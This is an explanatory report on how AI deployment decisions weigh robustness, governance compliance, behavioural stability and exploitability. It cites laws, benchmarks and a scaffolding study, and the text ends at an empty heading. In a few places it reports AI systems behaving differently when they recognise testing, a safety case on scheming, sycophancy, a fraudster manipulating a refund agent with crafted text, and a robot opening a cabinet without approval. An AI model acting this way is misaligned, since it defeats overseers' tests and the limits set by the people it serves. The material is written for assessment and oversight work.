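# Technical robustness, governance compliance, behavioural stability and exploitability in AI deployment decisions

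## What a deployment assessment has to decide

A deployment assessment examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system before a decision is made on whether to put it into use. The developer usually carries it out, sometimes with outside evaluators or a government agency, and it combines test results with documents about how the system works and who will run it. Most of the systems assessed are now built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They can write prose and computer code and, when connected to other software, send emails, change files or move money.

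Four properties matter in a deployment assessment: technical robustness, governance compliance, behavioural stability and exploitability. They are kept separate because a system can do well on one and badly on another, so an assessor who has tested only one does not know enough to call the system safe.

### A system, a use, its users and a period

A claim that a system is safe to deploy is incomplete unless it specifies which system is meant, for what use, by whom, and for how long. Safety engineers in fields such as aerospace and healthcare routinely specify these things. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the standard tool in these fields, the safety case, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment". Its example is a humanoid robot. In a care home,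 the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. The robot therefore needs a separate safety case for each setting, and a good safety record in one is little evidence that it is safe in the other.

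Users and scale also matter. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises most current safety tests of language models for leaving out who is using the system and for what purpose, and links that omission to test scores often failing to predict performance in real deployments. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) observes that a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose the same unsafe action causes more harm than one bad driver.

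The period is probably the easiest part of the claim to forget. A company that builds on another firm's model may find that the firm has changed it, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists updates outside the system owner's control among the ways AI disrupts older assurance methods. According to McDermid and colleagues, traditional practice scrutinised the first deployment more closely than later updates. That approach suits AI poorly, and Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors, call for criteria for updating and retracting an AI agent as well as releasing it, with reassessment while it operates. An assessment should therefore have an expiry date, or at least list the changes that would void it.

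A developer can release a system to everyone, release it to some people or with some functions blocked, or refuse to release it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, which it said happens in under 5% of sessions on average. It released Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. An assessment of whether the underlying model was safe to release would therefore have needed a separate answer for each product.

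Governments can also make the decision. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took both products offline days after that launch to comply with a US directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later, the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group, and in the same week OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. In other cases, the developer chooses the customers itself. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small number of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

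Refusals to release a model tend to be provisional. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google kept its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public "for now" while granting limited access. Anthropic later paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

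### Testing a model and assessing a system

The two Anthropic products share a model but are different systems, a distinction that everyday talk about AI blurs. Casper and Mindermann's glossary defines an AI model as a program, often created by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, in an application that people can use. For a deployment decision, it makes sense to define the system slightly more broadly, as a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, filters and the people who operate it. The people are included because the danger from a worrying discovery depends heavily on whether the company escalates the problem quickly or plays it down in favour of other priorities.

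Model tests mostly consist of feeding inputs to the model and scoring the outputs. Xia and Zhu (2024) point out in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* that a good score for the object-recognition model a car uses in parking does not make the car safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. With language models, tools can add abilities that the model lacks on its own, and filters can block abilities that it has. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. It found that the language around these tests often conflates resistance to specific prompts, which the tests do measure, with safety in general.

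A stronger position is that most safety questions make no sense for a model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*, using the example of phishing emails, which lure readers to a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about an urgent deadline. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model drafting the email has no access to. A model could refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails, so the defences have to be elsewhere, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. The argument is convincing for misuse of this kind, where harmful and harmless requests look identical. Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and hostile inputs. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes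 a model property*, holds that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Both papers leave room for model tests as evidence, and neither gives a reason to treat a model's score as settling whether to deploy it.

Even specialists can lose track of whether they are assessing a model or the system built around it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument by Google DeepMind that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers' intentions. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold (the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools and combines answers). They also had to infer who would use it, because the safety case covered "internal deployment" without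 specifying which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. These gaps matter for a claim of inability because a scaffold or memory may supply the missing ability. To address them, Casper and Mindermann propose that evaluation reports record the system version, the environment, the task, the method used to draw out the system's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.

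### Four properties of a refund agent

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the four properties. An online shop wants to deploy a customer-service agent that can take actions as well as write replies. The shop rents the language model from an outside supplier. The shop's written instructions require the agent to refund goods that arrive broken or never arrive, and allow but do not require a $10 goodwill payment when a parcel is late. The agent can read the order database and send money through a payment service. It must get an employee's approval before issuing any refund above $200.

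Technical robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs, tools or surroundings change without anyone intending harm. For example, if the payment service slows down, the agent might send a refund, receive no confirmation in time, assume the request failed and send it again, so that the customer gets the money twice. Misspelt messages, a renamed database field or a sudden rush of orders could cause similar problems.

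Governance compliance means that a system and its operator meet the laws, standards, published commitments and limits of authority that bind them, and can show that they do. The refund agent breaches it if it pays a customer $350 for a broken lamp without the employee's approval. An accuracy test would still count this as a success, because the customer was owed $350. If the shop keeps no record of approvals, it cannot show that the agent respected the limit, even on the days when it did. Compliance also depends on facts outside the software. The June directive against Anthropic concerned who could use its products, so making them more accurate would not have satisfied it.

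A system has behavioural stability if its conduct stays the same across repeated runs, long conversations, updates, and watched and unwatched conditions. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. Two customers whose parcels are each four days late might send the shop identical messages, and one might get the $10 while the other gets an apology. Both replies follow the shop's instructions, but the customers have a grievance and the shop cannot predict what its goodwill payments will cost. A difference between watched and unwatched conduct is more troubling. Casper and Mindermann report that some advanced systems can recognise when they are being tested and then behave differently, which would make a test a poor guide to conduct in use.

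Exploitability is how much harm an adversary who searches for weaknesses can make a system do within a stated budget and level of access. For example, a fraudster might try several dozen stories in a chat with the refund agent and discover that pasting a paragraph in the style of a courier's loss notice secures a refund for a parcel that arrived. The definition includes budget and access because a result means little without them. Twenty tries through the public chat window are a different test from a month's work with an employee's password. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly states that measuring resistance to attack involves specifying a threat model, a description of the attacker. Unlike the other three properties, exploitability is worse when it is higher.

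### The choice of vocabulary

Machine learning researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as stable performance under perturbations, adversarial interference and shifts in a system's input data, and treats adversarial robustness as one form of it. This report uses the term more narrowly, for resistance to unintended disturbance. It treats deliberate search for weaknesses as a matter of exploitability, and so describes what much of the literature calls high adversarial robustness as low exploitability.

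The reason for the split is that protection against accidents may give no protection against an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If noise garbles the text, the number no longer matches and the receiver notices. But an adversary who rewrites the message can calculate a matching checksum, so the receiver notices nothing. To stop the adversary, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

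Suppose one in a million ordinary messages to the refund agent happens to contain wording that triggers a wrongful refund. At 1,000 messages a day, the shop would expect one such accident about every 1,000 days and could reasonably ignore it. A fraudster who finds the wording can use it every few minutes. How often the weakness appears in honest traffic is therefore almost no help in estimating what it will cost once someone is looking for it.

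The line is not always clear, because an honest customer may paste in the same confusing paragraph that a fraudster would, and the text doesn't show intent. Lin and colleagues, who draw their own boundary by intent, accept that attackers can exploit a flaw that first appears by accident, and that a successful attack can cause the kind of harm that safety engineers worry about. They also note that different research communities use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. No major standard appears to use exactly the four terms defined above, and other divisions exist, such as the ten principles for managing AI agents that Casper and Mindermann set out. The four-way division is a working choice, and its value depends on whether it catches failures that a coarser one would miss.

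An AI system can do well on one of these properties and poorly on another, in three main ways. A robust system can be non-compliant, because reliable performance does not give anyone permission to run it. A compliant system can be unstable, because rules usually allow more than one course of conduct. And a stable system can be exploitable, because an attacker can rely on a weakness that responds the same way every time.

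## Technical robustness

Technical robustness is relative to a range of conditions. A refund agent might handle misspelt messages well but a slow payment service badly, so a buyer learns very little from a claim that it is robust unless the claim names the conditions. A usable claim lists the changes the system should withstand, how severe they may be, and how much performance the system may lose.

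Even an equipment upgrade can cause a model to make errors. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, mention an upgrade to a new X-ray machine, which can alter how images look to a model trained on the old machine's output. This can lead to errors even if the new images are better for a radiologist.

### Four kinds of change

Faults are failures in the parts around the model, such as a payment service that times out or returns a garbled response. In a changed environment, everything works but looks different. For example, the database might list its fields in another order or write dates with the day first. Rephrased inputs make the same request in different words, such as "the lamp I ordered arrived broken" instead of "my lamp came smashed". A changed deployment configuration gives the same model different instructions or a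 different scaffold, for example if the shop began splitting each complaint into sub-questions instead of sending it to the model whole.

Published lists are similar. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, lists fault, environment, prompt and adversarial robustness. This report covers adversarial robustness under exploitability because it concerns attacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers paraphrases, formatting changes, tool failures, altered data structures and "mild shifts". Neither list has a separate entry for a new scaffold.

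An assessor should report the four separately because they can test different parts of the system. Recovery from a timeout may depend on whether the scaffold retries, while recognising a paraphrase depends mostly on the model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that most models scored near the maximum under faults and changed environments but differed widely when instructions were paraphrased.

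Deployment configuration differs from the other factors because a system includes its scaffold, so changing the scaffold strictly speaking creates a new system. The question is then whether a result for one system applies to another. Developers often publish safety scores for a model on its own, and their customers then run the model inside a more elaborate system.

### The robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under a perturbation (a deliberate but harmless change to the test) by accuracy without it, with a ceiling of 1:

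robustness = min(accuracy under perturbation ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of test cases correctly in normal operation and 81% when the payment service sometimes fails to respond. The ratio is 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 0.90, so the agent keeps nine-tenths of its normal performance.

Dividing by the baseline separates robustness from ability, which allows a fair comparison of how much accuracy strong and weak systems lose under stress. It also lets an inaccurate agent score well, which is the measure's main weakness. An agent that gets 40% of cases right both in normal operation and under stress scores a perfect 1. This is higher than the score of the 0.90 agent, which is right about twice as often under the same stress. Reports should therefore give the baseline beside the ratio, and a deployer would do well to set a minimum for accuracy under stress as well.

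The same ratio can also correspond to different increases in errors. When accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the ratio is 0.90 and errors almost double, from 10 to 19 per 100 cases. A fall from 50% to 45% gives the same ratio, but errors rise only from 50 to 55. A shop that pays for every wrong refund would care whether it had nine extra errors or five, which the ratio doesn't show.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15

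The European Union's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems, which include those used for university admissions or credit checks, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, this requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as those in education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

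Under the accuracy requirement, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. For robustness, the system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within it or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Providers of systems that continue learning after release must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs and influence later behaviour. The cybersecurity requirement is to protect systems against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", including tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

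Nolte and colleagues interpret the AI Act as separating robustness from cybersecurity by intent, with unintentional causes under robustness and intentional ones under cybersecurity. This matches the distinction between technical robustness and exploitability, but other EU texts do not follow it. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) describes the EU's earlier principle of "technical robustness and safety" as including resilience to attack. Nolte and colleagues find a remnant of that usage in one of the AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but are not strictly binding. They also note that the EU's separate Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate threats, even though a certificate under it can count as proof of cybersecurity under Article 15 of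 the AI Act. A provider who sees "robustness" in an EU document should therefore check whether it includes attacks.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act defines neither robustness nor "consistent" performance, and that it leaves unclear what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness. A provider could therefore report accuracy under stress, the number of points lost, or the ratio of stressed to normal accuracy. The agent that scores 40% in all conditions would do badly on the first measure and perfectly on the other two. The article directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually settle which measure to use.

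Nolte and colleagues also identify a mismatch between the Act, which mostly regulates systems, and machine learning research, which mostly tests models. The importance of this mismatch depends on how much a model's test results change when the model is built into a system.

### The same models in four configurations

Gringras (2026) measured this directly in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, testing the February 2026 versions of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and logged the later departures from the plan.

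Each model was tested on 2,617 items from four benchmarks, each with a different meaning of a "safe" answer. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when a passage doesn't give enough information to answer a question about people. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The third benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and mixes requests a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound alarming. The fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user appears to believe.

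The model answered every item in four setups. In direct use, it answered the question with no scaffold. In the ReAct scaffold, it alternated between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model ("workers") answered them, and a final call combined the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained. The exclusions removed all of Gemini's sycophancy results because the provider had served the wrong model.

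Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time in direct use, 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold. Both losses fell within the two-point margin the study had set in advance as too small to matter. Under map-reduce the rate fell to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The robustness ratio for map-reduce is again 0.90.

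The loss was very uneven. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 64.2% but raised it by about eight points on the refusal benchmark. In Gringras's control test of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the average by less than one point, even though 30.9% of the individual answers switched between right and wrong. The robustness ratio compares averages, so it would be near 1 for this test despite those switches.

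### Why splitting the question lowered the score

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually did not pass the answer options to its workers. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, in none of the inputs to the first worker, and in at most five of the inputs to any other worker. The workers therefore answered open questions, and the last call, which did see the options, had to match their answers to one of the options.

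To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items on five models. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers in direct use and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering about 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The revised prompt also told workers to take the options into account, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery. When the models reasoned at greater length without splitting the question, their scores hardly fell or even rose, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the loss.

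Missing options thus probably explain much of the loss for most of the models, though they cannot explain Llama 4's. Gringras treats the drop as real for anyone who runs these tests through such a pipeline, but not as proof that the models themselves became less safe. The first point may matter more to a deployer. If the shop's agent must choose between a refund, a replacement and a refusal, and its scaffold omits these options from the workers' prompts, customers will get worse decisions whatever the model's underlying dispositions. The shop can check for this by reading the input to each call, as Gringras recommends auditors do.

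### The effect of question format

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested how much the format of a question matters by itself. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, producing 4,400 answers. Safety scores were higher on the open-ended questions: 99.2% against 94.3% on BBQ, 85.0% against 79.3% on TruthfulQA, and 53.3% against 33.7% on sycophancy. On MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison, the open-ended score was 9.2 points lower. Format also changed the ranking on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended one.

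These gaps measure differences in both question format and scoring method. A program extracted the letter from each multiple-choice answer, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved no differently. Another model audited 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but this is a small sample from one benchmark, and Gringras accepts that blind re-scoring by people would be a stronger check. It is safe to conclude only that question format and scoring together can change a safety score by more than most scaffolds do.

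Simple parsing errors can also distort scores. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a fallback rule for reading answers counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. When Gringras corrected the error, the gap between two frameworks shrank from 48 points to 15. Before the correction, an assessor who looked only at the final scores could easily have written a plausible account of why one framework was safer.

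### Opposite results for two models

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but the results for individual models were very different. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user, and the robustness ratio calculated from Gringras's figures.

| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | Change in points | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 0.66 |
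| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 1 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 | 1 |

A buyer of Opus 4.6 who relied on the average would expect no change but would get a model that gave in to users far more often. The ratio can also mislead when the baseline is low. Llama 4 resisted 11.0% of the time in direct use and 10.8% under the ReAct scaffold, which gives a ratio of 0.98 even though the model failed the test about nine times in ten.

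Gringras offers a tentative explanation for the split. When Opus 4.6 broke a question into parts, its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in about half of cases, against about a quarter for Llama 4. Both models gave in more often when those details appeared. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so nobody could have used it to predict either model's result. The explanation is also incomplete at best, because DeepSeek carried over such details more often than Opus 4.6 but lost only 4.2 points.

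### How reliable is one combined score?

If a model's results depend this much on the benchmark and the scaffold, an average over all of them may be a poor guide to how safe the model is compared with others. Gringras tested this with a generalizability coefficient, a statistic that psychologists developed for judging tests. It is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models, as opposed to the particular benchmarks and scaffolds the tester happened to choose:

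G = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + error variance)

A value of 1 would mean that a different selection of benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models in the same order, and a value of 0 would mean that the ranking was due entirely to the selection.

The estimated coefficient was 0.251. The study puts the variance between models at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of roughly 2.6 percentage points. The coefficient then implies an error of about 4.5 points in a model's combined score, which is larger than the typical difference between models. Most of this error comes from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. Gringras estimates that a much larger test, with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

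The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It is based on five models because Gemini lacked sycophancy results. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling those five models with replacement 10,000 times. With so few models, adding or removing one changes the estimate considerably. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates of 0, 0.37 and 0.58, all with intervals that included 0.

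A company might decide to release any model whose combined score exceeds 75%. If the true coefficient is near 0.879, a model that scores a few points above this threshold is probably safer than one that scores below it. If the coefficient is near 0, their order might reverse under another set of benchmarks. The data are compatible with both values, so the company has no basis for letting the combined score decide. A fixed threshold is harder to justify than a ranking, because it also depends on how hard the chosen benchmarks are. In this study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, about 33 times as much as the choice of scaffold. The interval does not show that combined scores are worthless, nor does Gringras claim this, and a study of several dozen models might find that they work tolerably well.

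The share for scaffolds is only 0.5%, partly because gains and losses cancel out. Scaffolds can still have large effects, as when DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

### Limits of the scaffolding study

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Small choices about prompt layout or answer extraction could have unintentionally favoured it. When Opus 4.6 is left out of the analysis, the small losses under two of the scaffolds are no longer statistically significant, but the map-reduce loss, which falls from 7.3 points to 5.6, remains clearly distinguishable from zero. The main finding therefore holds without Opus 4.6, although Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which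 raises a similar doubt.

The scaffolds were also simpler than many commercial ones. The ReAct version could not search the web or retrieve documents, so its near-zero effect may not hold for agents that can. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy, so the study did not test whether scaffolds or question formats similarly distort measurements of more dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks.

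### What a good result supports

A good robustness result supports a claim about the conditions tested, and a harder test supports a stronger claim. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their perturbations cover only some of the environment changes that agents meet in practice, so a score near the maximum may partly reflect a mild test.

Sample size also matters. Gringras calculated that with 500 cases in each condition and a baseline of 90%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 points. A shop that tries 50 refunds with a faulty payment service and sees no significant difference could easily have missed a serious loss. To claim that performance held up, the shop should decide beforehand how large a loss it would tolerate and show that the true loss is probably smaller. Gringras applied this standard to the three scaffolds on each of the four benchmarks, and only four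 of the 12 comparisons met it.

A defensible claim about the refund agent might be that, with a named model version and scaffold, its accuracy falls by no more than two percentage points when 20% of payment requests time out. The shop could rely on that claim during ordinary disruptions at the payment company. It would need another test before renaming its database fields or splitting complaints into sub-questions, and would have to repeat the original test when the supplier updated the model.

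## Governance compliance, and how a robust system can lack it

Governance compliance means following the rules that apply to an AI system, to the operator that runs it, and to the developer that made the model. A shop can measure how well its refund agent copes with a failing payment service and still not know whether the agent gets approval for refunds above $200, whether anyone keeps those approvals on file, or whether the developer assessed the model as promised.

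### Three layers of rules

Rules for the system set out which actions it has authority to take, which tools and data it may use, who can override it, and what records it must leave. The refund agent's $200 limit is one example. Engineers can build many such rules into software, for instance by making the payment service reject any larger refund without an approval code.

Rules for the operator cover the work people must do around the system. An operator may have to assess the system before using it, document the results, report serious incidents and oversee the system while it runs. It can neglect these duties even when its software works perfectly. For example, the shop fails to oversee its agent if its employee approves every request without reading it, even though the agent stays within its limit.

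Finally, the developer has to keep the promises in its safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. A company such as OpenAI is often both developer and operator, because it makes a model and also runs the service people use to access it.

Compliance at one layer is weak evidence of compliance at another. The refund agent could obey every limit the shop sets even if the supplier had skipped an assessment it promised. The shop would then be relying on a model that nobody had examined for the risks the assessment was meant to cover, and it could not detect this from the agent's daily behaviour.

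### Having a rule, following it and reducing risk

At every layer, an assessor needs to know whether a rule exists, whether people follow it, and whether following it reduces risk. The assessor can confirm that a rule exists by reading a document, but needs records, such as logs, dated decisions and the test results behind them, to confirm that people followed it. To find out whether the rule reduces risk, the assessor needs evidence about outcomes, such as how many fraudulent refunds the approval step stopped.

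Whether a safeguard complies with a rule is a separate question from whether it reduces risk. An employee who approves 300 refunds in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which satisfies a rule requiring logged human approval but probably stops very little fraud. A more careful colleague might catch most of the fraud but break the rule by forgetting to log the approvals.

A developer can also change its own rules. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A company cannot break a commitment it has dropped, so a perfect compliance record may reflect either good behaviour or few commitments.

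### Why good performance does not establish compliance

A robustness test keeps the task fixed, varies the conditions and scores the result. Compliance depends partly on facts that do not appear in the result. The refund agent's $350 payment for a broken lamp, for example, gets the same score whether or not an employee approved it.

The law can also change while the system stays the same. SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, took effect at the start of 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. A developer covered by the law but without a framework was therefore in breach from 1 January 2026, even if its models had not changed.

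To judge compliance, the assessor needs evidence of who had authority to permit an action, what process the company followed and when, and what records remain. A better performance test would not be enough, because identical behaviour can be compliant in one case and a breach in another.

Compliance also depends partly on robustness. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, so fragility can make such a system non-compliant. A good robustness result is therefore part of the evidence for compliance, but the provider still has to supply the rest.

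### Testing whether a system keeps to its limits

Engineers can test the system layer directly if they first write down what the system is allowed to do. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark that does this for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. They object that existing robot benchmarks mostly measure whether a robot completes its task, even though a robot can complete a task by doing something it isn't allowed to do.

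The benchmark has seven dimensions. The table adapts them to the refund agent, since most apply equally well to software that handles money.

| Dimension | What the test checks | How the refund agent might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised capability invocation | Whether the system uses only the actions it is allowed to use | It pays $350 without approval |
| Runtime drift | Whether it keeps to its limits as conditions worsen | The approval service goes offline and it pays anyway |
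| Recovery | Whether it handles failures safely and asks for help when it should | It resends a failed refund repeatedly without alerting staff |
| Policy portability | Whether rules that worked in one setting remain valid in another | It applies US refund rules to customers in France |
| Version upgrade safety | Whether it still works within its rules after a component changes | A new payment tool drops the approval field and the agent carries on |
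| Human override | How quickly and clearly a person can intervene | An employee cancels a payment after the agent has sent it |
| Audit completeness | Whether the records show what happened and who authorised it | The log contains the payment but not the approver's name |

Qin and colleagues describe a robot in a simulated kitchen that has to move a mug from the counter to the dining table. Another object hides the mug from view. The robot can open a cabinet to look for it, but the cabinet holds fragile items and the robot needs a supervisor's approval to open it. System A opens the cabinet without asking. System B asks, receives approval 1.2 seconds later and then opens it. Both deliver the mug, so both get a full score for the task.

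The governance scores differ. One of System A's four actions was unauthorised, a rate of 0.25. The benchmark's capability score is the average of three quantities: one minus that rate, one minus a normalised count of the blocks the system bypassed, and one minus the rate at which it exceeded the trust placed in it. System A scores (0.75 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.58, while System B scores 1. System A also loses marks for its records because its log contains no decision on whether it was allowed to open the cabinet.

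The test for runtime drift degrades sensors and slows communications, as an ordinary robustness test might, but it scores whether the robot still respects its limits. A robot that slows down, stops and calls a supervisor may do badly on task completion and well on governance. To prevent a robot from scoring well by refusing everything, the benchmark also measures whether its requests for review were correct and whether it recovered from failures.

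EmbodiedGovBench is still mainly a design. Qin and colleagues describe prototype testing software, but the kitchen figures illustrate how to calculate the scores and are not measurements of real robots. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated the weights against evidence, so the 0.58 means little by itself. The useful finding in the example is that the robot opened a cabinet it should have left shut. Qin and colleagues have also published a series of proposals for building governable robots, and the benchmark is most informative for systems with that kind of architecture. An independent team would need to run it on several different designs before a buyer could rely much on the scores.

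Even a well-tested version of the benchmark would cover only part of governance compliance. It can detect that a robot lacked permission to open a cabinet, but it cannot establish whether the owner set sensible permissions, trained the supervisor, or reported accidents to the authorities.

### What SB 53 and the Code of Practice require

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has two central requirements. The largest AI developers must publish frameworks explaining how they evaluate and mitigate risks, and they must then follow their own frameworks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

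SB 53 lets developers decide much of what their safety plans contain. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor. He said a developer must adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it, but may change it as needed. Two developers could therefore behave identically and only one be in breach, because its plan promised more.

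Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office, which oversees these providers, a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. Judging by Johnston's account of SB 53, the EU seems to constrain the framework's content more than California does. California, however, requires developers to publish the framework, so outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Stelling and colleagues add that the Californian requirement also covers models a company uses only internally.

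OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the fuller framework it maintains under the EU Code. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The harms it addresses include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

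The framework also indicates what evidence of compliance should exist. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An inspector could ask for this justification, check that it was written before the release, and trace its conclusions to test results. OpenAI also describes procedures for investigating safety incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines. For each incident, the inspector would want to know when staff first noticed it, who decided whether it was reportable, and when the authorities heard about it.

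The public sees less. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. The card can show that a company tested for a risk, but the company chooses what to include. Outside auditors could provide the missing information if there were enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, points out that the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist, and that there is not yet a pool of certified assessors.

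### What companies have promised

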